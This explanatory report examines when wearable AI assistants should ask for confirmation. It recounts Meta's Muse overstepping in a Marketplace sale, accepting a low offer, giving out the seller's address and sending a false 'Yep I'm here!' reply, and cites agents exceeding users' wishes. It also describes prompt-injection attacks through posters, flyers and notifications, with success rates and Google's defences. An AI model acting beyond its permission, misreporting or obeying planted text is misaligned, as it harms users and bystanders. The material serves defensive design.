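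A spoken "yes" is riskiest just after the assistant has asked a question, because a friend may have asked the wearer something at the same moment and the assistant may accept the answer meant for the friend. For a trip, saying the destination would be safer than saying "yes", because few people say "JFK" by accident and someone who isn't paying attention can't supply it. But the wearer has to say it where others can hear.

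Nodding avoids that problem but can be misread in conversation. The motion sensors in smart glasses can detect head gestures, as Yuan and colleagues explain, and Lee and colleagues built nods into Sensible Agent, where little was at stake. When the wearer is talking with a friend, the friend may think a nod to the assistant is for them, and the assistant may treat a nod to the friend as approval for a purchase. A thumbs-up held for a second is harder to make by mistake, but it looks odd in a meeting.

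Touching the frame is often the simplest way to confirm an action if the wearer has a free hand. All 12 models of smart glasses that Yuan and colleagues compare have touch controls, while only six have a display. A wearer could brush the control while pushing the glasses up their nose, so a purchase should need something more deliberate than one tap, such as a long press.

A watch may be the best compromise for confirming a ride. It can show the airport, entrance and fare together, and if it locks when the owner takes it off, a tap is reasonable evidence that the owner approved. The traveller has to put down one bag to tap but doesn't have to find the phone. For larger purchases, the phone still has the most room for details and the strongest identity check. Even the four researchers who wore VisionClaw every day wouldn't trust it to buy things without an on-screen check.

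### What a high approval rate shows

The most quoted figure on approval fatigue comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask before running most commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Meta wants you to trust Muse, its new AI agent* (Kantra, 2026) cites the 93% figure in warning that Muse's users will click through its requests too.

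A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people aren't paying attention. If a share *q* of the requests are right, users catch a share *r* of the wrong ones, and they approve everything else, the approval rate is

*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*).

The approval rate alone doesn't show how accurate an agent is or how carefully users check its requests. Suppose users approve every correct request. If 93% of requests are correct and users catch every mistake, they approve 93%. If only 70% are correct and users catch about 23% of the mistakes, they also approve 93%.

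Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, but still thinks the figure suggests that many users click by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. This is some evidence that people read what seems to need a decision, but it has the same weakness as the approval rate, because plans may be wrong more often than commands.

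People also admit to approving requests without reading them carefully. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 users of AI agents said they read consent requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. These accounts support the idea of approval fatigue, but they don't show how many mistakes people miss. Researchers have to plant mistakes to measure that.

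### How many planted mistakes people catch

Anthropic had a research vendor test whether 1,053 paid professional testers would approve a clearly dangerous command. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with the command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is much better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate, because the commands were equally obvious throughout.

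The result probably understates how careful people are with their own affairs. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they worked in a test environment where their own code wasn't at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it was comparing the testers with an automated check it wanted to make the default.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people and tasks much closer to those of a wearable assistant. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day that included an airport ride. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were needed for the tasks the participants had set, and seven went beyond them. One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the ten that a language model had flagged in advance, including all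 seven unrequested ones.

| Unrequested action | Approved when asked about all 18 | Approved when asked about 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% |
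| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% |

The group that saw every action stopped 59.6% of the unrequested ones. One of these was a call to the airport, which someone might reasonably want even if they hadn't asked for it. Excluding the call raises the figure to about 68%. About a third of participants still let the agent buy a lounge pass or read private messages, although they had the details in writing and spent an average of eight seconds on each request. They may have been more relaxed because no real money or messages were at stake.

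In the earlier airport example, asking the traveller to confirm was worthwhile for a $5 mistake if they caught at least 40% of errors. For a $400 mistake, asking was better than booking by hand only if they caught at least 96%. Yan's participants would meet the lower threshold but not the higher one, and Anthropic's testers would meet neither.

A traveller might do better than either group, because they know where they are flying from and would lose their own money on a mistake. They also get far fewer requests in a day than a programmer does in an hour. But everyone in these studies could read and reread the request. Researchers could easily fill this gap by letting people book rides through audio glasses for a few weeks, occasionally announcing the wrong airport, and comparing how many mistakes they catch with how many people catch when reading the same words on a phone.

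Wearers' confidence wouldn't be a good substitute for this measurement. Yan's participants said they felt in control regardless of how much they had stopped. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects, and those who missed them were often highly confident. Some made only general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem. A traveller who is reassured to hear that a car is six minutes away has made the same kind of check, because a car mistakenly booked to LaGuardia could also be six minutes away.

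A better screen may not solve this either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. If a confirmation is shown on the lens instead of spoken, the wearer doesn't have to hold the details in memory, but they still have to compare them with what they wanted.

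### Asking only about what is unusual

An assistant could carry out routine actions without asking and request confirmation only for the rest, so that a request would surprise the wearer. Anthropic has gone further in this direction than most companies. In August it made an automated check the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans, and in October it announced that most of its other apps would follow. The check lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones, and the agent then has to find another route. After three blocks in a row, the user has to step in.

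In the test with planted commands, this check blocked 89% of them. The testers refused only six commands that it would have allowed, so combining the two would have raised the total to only 89.6%. The check does less well on subtler cases. Anthropic found that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, usually because it detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it.

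The same difficulty would arise more often with rides, because a ride to the wrong airport would look ordinary under this kind of check, as it did under the sample mandate. The software would need to compare the destination with an independent record, such as a boarding pass.

It also isn't clear that people catch more unrequested actions when an assistant asks less often. Yan's second group received ten requests instead of 18 and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of eight, yet it stopped a slightly smaller share of unrequested actions (53.9% compared with 59.6%). A session of 18 actions may be too short for people to tire, so fewer requests could help more over several months. Anthropic's figures give this only limited support, since its testers caught just 17% even at the start of a session.

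Letting users decide what counts as unusual worked worse. A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions they hadn't requested. Some of this group joined after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them. An "ask me" rule only postpones the decision until the wearer has less time to think.

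If wearers say "always" just to end the questions, the assistant can at least limit what "always" covers. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that turned "Always Allow" into permission within a stated boundary, such as emails to one company. Participants granted lasting permission about 3.5 times as often as with ordinary requests, but none of it was unlimited. When an assistant on glasses asks to book a ride home, "always" could cover only rides to that address at about that fare.

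### Leaving time to cancel or undo

For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel before the assistant goes ahead. This is implicit confirmation with a fixed time to object. For example, the assistant could say "Ordering your usual coffee" and wait ten seconds, and a wearer who wants the coffee wouldn't need to respond.

A countdown that lets the assistant act unless the wearer objects works only if the wearer hears it. Skiers have set off emergency calls because they didn't hear the countdown through their helmets. Audio glasses can't tell whether the wearer heard anything over a passing bus, so a countdown suits a small purchase, such as a $5 coffee, better than a large one, such as a flight. The countdown should start after the assistant finishes speaking, and any objection should stop it, including a shake of the head or "no, the other one".

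Making actions reversible gives the wearer longer to notice a mistake. An email program can hold a message for a minute before sending it, and an assistant can choose a refundable room over a slightly cheaper nonrefundable one. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that requests for approval show whether the user could recover from the action. The assistant might say, "You can cancel free for five minutes", which takes about three seconds and helps the wearer judge how carefully to listen.

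Being able to cancel doesn't help a traveller who discovers the mistake at LaGuardia. A written summary on their phone or watch would help if it arrived while cancelling was still free, since they may look at the screen for some other reason before then. Cancelling also helps only if they can get another ride. A traveller might be able to cancel a shared airport shuttle for free but not get a seat on the next one.

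### Saving approvals for a screen

Some actions can wait until the wearer next has a phone in their hand. Someone could dictate five replies on the walk to work and approve them together at a desk, where they can read each one and see who will receive it. They can then correct mistakes before anything is sent, and the assistant doesn't have to interrupt them five times in the street.

Grouping approvals changes where people give them, but not how many they give. A list of 40 items with an "Approve all" button would bring back the reflexive approval that grouping was supposed to prevent. Short lists with payments and new recipients at the top would help.

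A finished result also doesn't show how the assistant reached it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise while the agent works. A shopping basket might look fine on a screen that evening even though the assistant skipped the cheaper shop because its page wouldn't load. Experienced users don't rely on a final review alone. The 17 developers Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* also set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and watched parts of it live. A wearer can set limits and plan at home the night before, but watching live needs a screen, and so does following Google's advice to monitor tasks.

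Grouping approvals for later also doesn't work for urgent actions. A wearer who orders a car needs it now, and a message like "I'm running ten minutes late" is useless by the time the wearer sits down to approve it.

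## Whether other people's words and signs can trigger an action

A wearable assistant can hear a friend beside the wearer, an announcement on a platform or a television in a bar, and its camera may capture any sign in view. The wearer hasn't given the people behind these words permission to spend money or send messages. But the words reach the assistant through the same microphones and camera as the wearer's own requests, so it has to work out which words are instructions. It can get this wrong by accident or because someone is trying to deceive it.

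### Accidental activation

The best-known accident involves Amazon's Echo, a smart speaker that activates when it detects the name of its assistant, Alexa. In January 2017, a San Diego news programme covered a six-year-old in Texas who had reportedly ordered a dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through her parents' Echo. When the presenter repeated "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse", Echo speakers in viewers' homes made purchases too, according to a local report cited by Fortune (2017).

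Those purchases probably didn't happen on the scale the headlines suggested, if they happened at all. The television may well have woken the speakers, but Amazon told Adweek that Alexa needed a spoken "yes" before it bought anything, and a source told the magazine there had been no influx of dollhouse orders. The fact-checking site Snopes couldn't get its own devices to order anything without a confirmation, and found no viewer who had received an unwanted dollhouse.

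A confirmation is good protection against this kind of accident. Suppose an assistant wakes by mistake once a day, one in 100 of these activations picks up something that sounds like an order, and a stray "yes" follows one in 50 of those. Each wearer would then make an accidental purchase about every 100 days without a confirmation, and once in nearly 14 years with one. The protection is much weaker against a prankster standing next to the wearer, who can supply both the order and the "yes".

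In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of television to several smart speakers and excluded the cases where someone said the wake word. The devices that woke most often did so about once every two and a half hours. Phrases such as "I'm sorry" could be mistaken for "Hey Siri", and unclear or foreign speech caused more mistakes. Most activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of the repeated tests, so manufacturers can't solve the problem just by listing the phrases that cause it.

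When a smart speaker detects a possible wake word, a more powerful recogniser in the cloud checks the same sound and can cancel the activation. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, found that Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft all used this second check. An Echo took only a second or two to stop when the cloud recogniser rejected the sound, but some sounds passed both checks.

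False activations remain a problem in 2026. Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026), in *Not All Speech Is Intent*, tested a filter at Samsung that examines a request after the assistant has woken and transcribed it. Of 1,309 activations that users hadn't intended, the filter let through 57% to 82%, depending on the confidence required to block one. At the setting that let through 57%, it blocked 7% of genuine requests that had problems such as background noise. A version that didn't learn from earlier mistakes let through only 45%, but it blocked 21% of those genuine requests. These figures don't measure how often false activations occur.

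Television can falsely trigger even software designed to recognise when someone is addressing a device. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) describes one such detector, whose rate of false triggers in tests rose from 2.1% to 7.8% when a television was on. The most common cause was characters asking each other questions.

Meta accidentally demonstrated the problem on glasses at its Connect event in September 2025. During a live demonstration, a chef in a kitchen on Meta's campus said, "Hey Meta, start Live AI". Live AI is a mode that gives continuous help based on what the wearer is doing. According to UploadVR, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, later explained that the venue's loudspeakers had broadcast the chef's words and every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building had started Live AI. The glasses not only woke up but also carried out a stranger's command, although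 it involved no spending.

### Telling the wearer's voice from other voices

It is easier to distinguish the wearer's voice from a bystander's on smart glasses than on a smart speaker, because one of the glasses' microphones sits close to the wearer's mouth. The two voices reach the microphones with different patterns of strength and timing, which software can use to separate them.

*Multi-Channel Differential ASR for Robust Wearer Speech Recognition on Smart Glasses* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Meta of how accurately smart glasses transcribe the wearer's speech while someone else is talking. The researchers put Ray-Ban Meta glasses on a mannequin with an artificial mouth and played a second voice from 72 positions, up to two metres away. A recogniser trained only on recordings of the wearer had a word error rate of 27.3%. Training it on recordings with a second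 voice lowered the rate to 7.4%. Adding the signal from the microphone nearest the mouth and a detector for bystanders' speech lowered it to 6.3%, about the same as when nobody else was talking.

This result is impressive, but the second voice never had more than a tenth of the power of the wearer's, so the test doesn't cover a bystander who shouts or leans in. The test also measured transcription, not whether the glasses acted on the wrong person's words. Even the best model in the *WearVox* tests sometimes failed to distinguish a request from other talk.

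Glasses also have to separate speech from the sound of their own loudspeakers. In a simulation described in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, the playback was louder than the speech, and the glasses got 66.3% of a conversation partner's words wrong. Cancelling the echo reduced this to 13.8%.

An assistant that recognizes the wearer's voice can still act by mistake, because the wearer talks to other people too. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* gives the example of a user who speaks to a device, then turns to someone else and says "do it again". The assistant could then repeat the user's last command when nobody wanted it to.

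### From web pages to posters

A bystander who shouts an order at someone's glasses is trying to pass as the wearer. In prompt injection, the attacker's words are usually part of the material the assistant reads while doing a task for its user. A language model receives this material together with the user's request. Software can label the two, but the model still has to interpret both and may treat a sentence in the material as a new instruction.

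*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) calls instructions planted in web content the primary new threat to browsers with AI agents. The instructions can be on a malicious website, in an advertisement on a legitimate site, or in a customer's review. A browser agent is exposed only to the pages it opens, but a wearable's camera also picks up posters, product labels, meeting slides and slogans on clothing, and its microphone picks up announcements and conversations at the next table. Someone who puts up a sign needs no access to the wearer's phone or accounts. The wearer may not notice the sign, or may ignore it because it makes no sense to a person.

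The assistant's exposure to other people's words and signs depends on when its camera and microphone are on. Google keeps the camera on its glasses off until the wearer asks for it, so a poster can affect the assistant only if it appears in a picture the wearer requested. An assistant that watches all day to infer what the wearer needs also takes in the posters on the route to work. Overheard speech is harder to handle than text because it may be in the same recording as the wearer's request.

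Google gives three examples of what an injected instruction could make Gemini do while it operates a phone app: place an order without confirmation, change the delivery address or other information, and send messages through the app's chat. The changed address may be the hardest for a wearer to notice, because the food, shop and price would all match what they asked for.

### Tests with text in real rooms

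Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest laboratory evidence in *Devil in the Lens*. They placed misleading printed text in indoor scenes, took more than 200 pictures with Meta's glasses, and gave the pictures to 12 AI models with questions a wearer might ask, such as which way the exit was or whether it was safe to walk ahead. They intended the text to make the models refuse to answer, give wrong directions, overlook stairs, or produce offensive or biased descriptions.

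Results varied greatly between models, and distance mattered more than lighting or viewing angle. The table shows how often the text misled five of the models.

| Model | Text 1 metre away | Text 2.5 metres away |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 0% |

On some tasks, the risk was much higher than these figures. In bright pictures taken within two metres, the text misled Qwen3-VL-235B every time on refusals, directions and stairs. Claude Sonnet 4 never gave the wrong direction, but it was wrong about the stairs 61.5% of the time. Larger models were often easier to mislead, so a company can't assume a more capable model will be safer.

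The study measured only the models' answers. No model could operate an app or spend from an account, and the researchers tested the models directly, without the protections a company might add to its glasses. However, Li and colleagues cite earlier research, called CHAI, in which deceptive text in the surroundings affected the decisions of embodied AI systems, a category that includes robots.

They also tested a filter that finds text in a picture, estimates whether it is an attempt to give instructions, and hides it from the model if so. With this filter, the attacks' success rate fell to 23% or less for every model and task. Hiding all text would be simpler, but people buy these glasses partly to have signs and menus read to them. Someone who knew how the filter worked might find wording it misses.

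### What has happened to people who wear them

There seems to be no public report of a malicious sign or a stranger's deliberate remark causing glasses to buy something or send a message. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people owned glasses that could do either before this autumn. The incident at Connect shows that other people's speech can start a function on real glasses, but it was an accident and the function was harmless.

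The evidence is stronger for the phone that the glasses rely on. Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026) reports that security researchers at SafeBreach showed ordinary app notifications could lead Gemini to take actions its user hadn't knowingly approved, and that Google has since mitigated the problem. The researchers were testing the assistant, so their finding doesn't show that criminals had used the weakness, but it matters for glasses that read notifications aloud.

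Criminals have started to try prompt injection on the web, but not yet with much skill. When Google (2026) searched public web pages for it, most of the suspicious text was harmless, such as research papers and teaching material. A small number of pages tried to make an AI system send out private data. Google didn't see significant amounts of the more advanced attacks that researchers had already published, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. The search used a collection of two to three billion pages a month but left out social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

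Posters are probably less attractive to criminals than web pages for now. A web page can reach agents anywhere in the world, while a poster reaches only passers-by whose glasses photograph it. Posters will become more attractive if millions of people wear glasses that can make payments.

### Google's defences, applied to one order

Google has published the most detail about its defences for its Chrome browser, where Gemini can also act for the user. Parker describes several layers meant to make attacks difficult and costly. In May, Google was still building similar safeguards into Android, so it isn't clear how many of them protect a request made through its glasses today. Google also doesn't publish how many attacks each layer stops. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of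 problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

Suppose a wearer looks at a restaurant's flyer and says, "Order the large margherita from here to my home," but the flyer contains text designed to make the assistant change the delivery address.

Google's rule is that Gemini starts to operate an app only when the user tells it to. That doesn't help here, because the wearer did ask for a pizza. The rule would help if the flyer had merely been on a nearby wall, since it protects best against text the wearer never asked about. It would not protect an assistant that starts tasks because it infers that the wearer needs them.

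Recognising the wearer's voice doesn't help either, since the wearer did make the request. It would stop some accidents like the one at Connect, but Schönherr and colleagues note that voice profiles on smart speakers weren't designed for security, and that a similar voice or a recording can fool them. A button with a fingerprint sensor, like the one on Meta's Muse Charm, is a better check on who started the request, though it doesn't check what the assistant then reads.

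Treating the flyer as data would address the attack directly. In Chrome, Google uses spotlighting, which tells the model to strongly prefer the user's instructions to anything on the page. Google also trains Gemini on known attacks and uses another model to scan each page for prompt injection. But the model could still follow instructions on the page, and Parker acknowledges that the scan can't flag everything. The assistant also can't ignore the flyer, because it needs the name of the restaurant. Some requests ask it to follow written instructions, such as "Do what this parking sign says."

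Chrome's next layer is a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action before the browser carries it out. It receives a description of the proposed action but not the unfiltered page, so text on the page can't influence it directly. If an action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic rejects it and the first model must plan again. Meta's Sentinel also runs outside the main model, but it checks actions against the user's permissions. In the pizza example, the critic should reject the new address because the wearer said "home".

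This works less well when the wearer refers to something in view. If they hold up an invitation and say, "Send a pizza to this address", a critic that can't see the invitation can't tell the right address from a false one. If it can see the invitation, the text on it could mislead the critic too. Separate software could copy out the address and show the critic only that. The critic could then compare it with the address the assistant plans to use, but this check would fail if the software had copied the wrong one.

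Limits on apps and destinations reduce the damage when the other layers fail. Chrome's design restricts the agent to sites related to the task and lets it click and type on only some of them. The simpler first version didn't separate read-only sites from the rest. On phones, Google designs Gemini to use only the permitted apps that are relevant to the task. This should keep Gemini out of the wearer's email when it orders a pizza, but it doesn't protect the delivery address, which is inside the restaurant's app. A rule allowing deliveries only to saved addresses would stop the attack, as long as the agent couldn't add to the list. It would also block a pizza delivery to the party on the invitation until the wearer approved that address.

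The last layer of protection is asking the user to confirm an action. Chrome asks before opening sensitive sites, such as banking sites, that are on a fixed list, and nothing the model reads can remove a site from that list. For purchases and messages, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to" pause. Google's promise for phones is just as cautious, so the agent may never ask the wearer about a changed delivery address.

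If the assistant does ask the wearer to confirm, the wording of the question matters. A wearer would say yes to "Your margherita is $16. Shall I order it?" even if the pizza were about to go to a stranger, because the question doesn't mention the address. "Deliver to 9 Grove Street instead of home?" gives them a good chance of noticing the change. The software has to check the order against the wearer's saved address without relying on the model, because a model misled by the flyer may describe the new address as home.

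## Which decisions can be handed over

Price is the easiest measure of how much a decision matters, and a bank can enforce a limit on it, but it misses many of the decisions people care about most. For example, a rule requiring the wearer's approval for every purchase over $50 would not stop a malicious flyer from diverting a $16 pizza to a stranger, because the pizza costs the same wherever it is delivered.

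In Yan's simulated day, participants' approval of the agent's unrequested actions varied far more among the free actions than between the two that cost money, so they were evidently judging by something other than cost.

### The sale of a CA$15 keyboard

Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day in late September 2026. One listing was for a Logitech keyboard priced at CA$15, according to the screenshots described in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*. Muse accepted an offer that Robb later called a lowball price, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged for the buyer to come that evening.

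The buyer drove for 30 minutes, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*. Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) reconstructs the visit from the message Muse later sent Robb. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 and wrote several times. At 9:27 an automatic reply from Robb's account told him "Yep I'm here!" Nobody came down, and at 9:38 he left and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse apologized to the buyer in Robb's name and only then explained to Robb what had happened, according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* (2026). The two men later made up, and the buyer came back for something else.

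David Singleton of Meta's Muse team first replied that the company had investigated similar reports and consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb answered that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer had arrived. Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that the screenshots couldn't settle the matter, because Muse might have acted within a permission Robb had already granted.

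EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) explains that Robb went through the records with Meta and learned that his "Allow Always" permission for Marketplace messages covered a reply template containing the pickup address he had given Muse. Singleton said Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". According to Robb, the company intends to make the prompt clearer.

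Robb believed he had given narrower permission and that Muse would check with him before accepting an offer or giving out his address, according to the Associated Press account published in the Los Angeles Times as *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). His account and Meta's can both be true, because permission to send messages can cover describing the condition of the keys, accepting an offer and inviting someone to the seller's home. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* distinguishes permission for a task from approval of each action within it.

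Muse has less freedom to buy than to sell. It needs the user's permission for each purchase, even from a shop where the user has saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Muse would therefore have to ask Robb before spending CA$15 on a keyboard, but it could sell his keyboard and send a stranger to his building without asking.

A clearer prompt might have kept the address private, but it wouldn't have prevented the other errors. "Yep I'm here!" would have been false whatever permissions Muse had. For another item, Muse apparently suggested that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, even though his instruction was clear. Meta acknowledged that error.

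### What the assistant would know on glasses

When Muse launched in September, it didn't yet run on Meta's glasses, but Axios described support for them as coming soon. In its message to Robb, Muse suggested that it stop saying he was home in automatic replies when it couldn't verify that. An assistant on glasses whose sensors run all day often could verify it. The phone's position alone would have shown that Robb was out, and the glasses' camera might have shown whether he was free to talk.

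With this information, the assistant could have held back the false reply. It could also have told Robb about the visitor at 9:15, giving him 23 minutes to write to the buyer himself. But the glasses can give wrong information about the wearer too, since a pair left charging on the kitchen table would indicate that Robb was at home even if he had gone out.

Even with reliable sensing, Muse would have had no authority to invite anyone. If Robb had been at home, "Yep I'm here!" would have been true, but a stranger would still have been waiting downstairs for a seller who hadn't agreed to anything. An accurate reply can also do more harm than a false one, since "He's out until ten" would tell the buyer, a stranger, that the flat is empty. An assistant with better sensing therefore needs tighter limits on what it may tell other people.

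### Five tests of a consequential decision

Five tests describe what made the keyboard sale serious better than its price does.

Whether a decision can be handed over depends partly on whether the wearer can undo the action. A traveller can often cancel a car for a small fee, but Robb couldn't make the buyer forget his address. The wearer also can't take back data the agent has already read, as Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, points out in the Los Angeles Times.

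It also matters whether the action affects someone else. The buyer drove for half an hour and went home without a keyboard. Wearers can accept the risk of a mistake for themselves, but not for a buyer who thinks he is dealing with a person.

An action may reveal something about the wearer even when it is exactly what they wanted. A ride to a clinic gives the ride company a hint about the passenger's health. The harm from a disclosure depends on the person as well as the information. Robb lives in a building with security, and he said the visit could have been far worse for someone more vulnerable.

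The fourth test is whether the right choice depends on values the assistant can't observe. An assistant can look up which airport a flight leaves from, but not whether Robb would rather take a low price tonight or wait a week for a better one. He may not have known himself until the offer arrived. More sensors help the assistant gather facts, but they help much less with preferences the wearer hasn't formed.

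Finally, the wearer may want to make the decision personally. Suppose an assistant learns that the father of the wearer's friend has died, and it sends the friend a kind message. The message comforts the friend, and the wearer would have written much the same thing. Many people would still be sorry to discover that they hadn't chosen to send it.

Each of the five tests affects a quantity in Horvitz's rule for when to act. An action that can't be undone or that affects other people usually has a higher cost *C* when it goes wrong. Values the assistant can't observe lower *p*, the probability that it is right. Disclosure and the loss of a personal decision lower *B*, the benefit of a correct action, because they happen even when the assistant acts correctly. If *B* falls to zero, the threshold that *p* must exceed, *C* / (*B* + *C*), becomes 1, and no degree of accuracy justifies acting alone.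 This seems right for the message to the grieving friend.

### The tests applied to five decisions

The answers in the table are judgements about typical cases.

| Decision | Can it be undone? | Who else does it affect? | What does it reveal? | Does it depend on hidden values? | Would the wearer want to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride home | Usually, for a fee | The driver, slightly | Home address | Rarely | Rarely |
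| Ride for a child | Not easily once the child is in the car | The child and whoever meets them | Where the child will be | Often | Usually |
| Message to an employer | Rarely once someone has read it | Colleagues | Sometimes health or plans | Often | Usually |
| Medication reorder | Often only until it ships | Rarely anyone | A health condition | Only if something has changed | Rarely for a repeat |
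| Call for help | Only partly once a crew has left | Dispatchers and other patients | Location and condition | Sometimes | Yes, if able to |

A mandate suits the wearer's own ride home, but a parent should approve each ride that takes an eight-year-old home from school. The parent has to decide whether to put the child in a car with a stranger at all, and someone has to be there when the child arrives. The assistant can still find the car and follow it on the map. Both rides can cost $18 and use the same function in the same app, so the mandate should cover only rides the wearer takes, since a price limit wouldn't separate the two.

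Messages to an employer vary even more. An assistant could reasonably send "I'm running ten minutes late" automatically, but not "I won't be in, I'm at the hospital." Both go through the same app to the same person, so a permission for "messages to my manager" covers both. A wearer could instead allow one fixed sentence in which only the number of minutes changes. They should read the template before approving it, since Robb's contained his address.

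A repeat prescription is as routine as a daily coffee order unless the doctor changes the dose. An assistant that works from past orders would then buy the old strength, and the wearer might not be able to tell from the price. This decision can usually wait, though. Someone with a week's supply left can check the order on a phone that evening, which takes little effort and is more private than naming the medicine aloud on a bus.

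An automatic emergency call fails most of the tests but is still justified when an injured wearer can't respond. Even a very consequential decision can therefore be right to hand over if waiting would do more harm. This doesn't extend to a general agent, which may stop at a login page or wait indefinitely for a tap. Google advises people not to use its screen automation in emergencies.

An emergency can also look like an ordinary errand. "Get me a ride to the hospital" may come from someone visiting a relative or from someone with chest pain, and the fare doesn't show how urgent the trip is. If the assistant hears strained breathing, it would do better to ask whether to call an ambulance than to compare ride prices.

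### Whether one level of autonomy can suit every task

A company could give its assistant a fixed degree of independence instead of judging decisions one by one. Researchers have ranked such degrees for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels by the role the user keeps. The last column of the table applies these levels to the keyboard.

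| Level | User's role | How Muse would sell the keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Robb directs every step, and Muse carries it out |
| 2 | Collaborator | Robb and Muse share the work, and he can edit or take over any reply |
| 3 | Consultant | Muse runs the sale but asks Robb which price and pickup times he prefers |
| 4 | Approver | Muse runs the sale and asks only before risky steps, such as giving out his address |
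| 5 | Observer | Muse does everything, and Robb can read the log or switch it off |

"Allow Always" had in effect made Robb an observer for Marketplace messages, though he thought he was an approver. He would still have been an approver for purchases, so Muse was working at two levels for the same person on the same day.

The names of levels can also mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' scheme, which names the user's role, with a 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues, which names the AI's role. In the 2023 scheme, a consultant is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scheme the consultant is the user and the agent takes the initiative. A company that advertised its glasses as working at "consultant level" could mean either.

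None of levels 1, 2, 3 or 5 works for all five decisions. An assistant at level 2 would leave an unconscious wearer on the ground, because it needs a person to work with. At level 5, it would send the hospital message to the employer without anyone reading it first. The off switch at level 5 wouldn't help much, because Robb couldn't have stopped a sale he hadn't heard about.

Level 4 comes closest, because the assistant can send the coffee order and stop for approval before sending the message. But someone still has to define which steps are risky, and Robb's understanding of that differed from what Muse did. Feng and colleagues would let the user set conditions for approval before the agent starts, but they don't resolve how to keep users from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals.

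The right level of autonomy can also change within a single task. Sood thinks an agent could usefully answer questions about availability or negotiate within a price range the seller has set, but would never let one arrange an in-person pickup. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the early messages in a keyboard sale would be at level 4 or 5, and the last ones, about the pickup, at level 1 or 2.

One advantage of a single level is that people can remember it. Robb's trouble began when he misunderstood a setting, and a wearer with 30 settings will probably misunderstand several. Defining permissions by their effect might reduce the number of settings. Most people can decide whether an assistant "may tell people where I live", and the answer can apply in every app. To decide on "Allow Marketplace messages", they have to guess what the messages will contain.

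### What people choose to hand over

Most people say they would hand over few decisions when researchers ask them in advance. Few British adults in the YouGov survey expected to let AI make a payment for them, and at most 19% of the rules that participants in Yan's study set beforehand allowed the agent to act alone.

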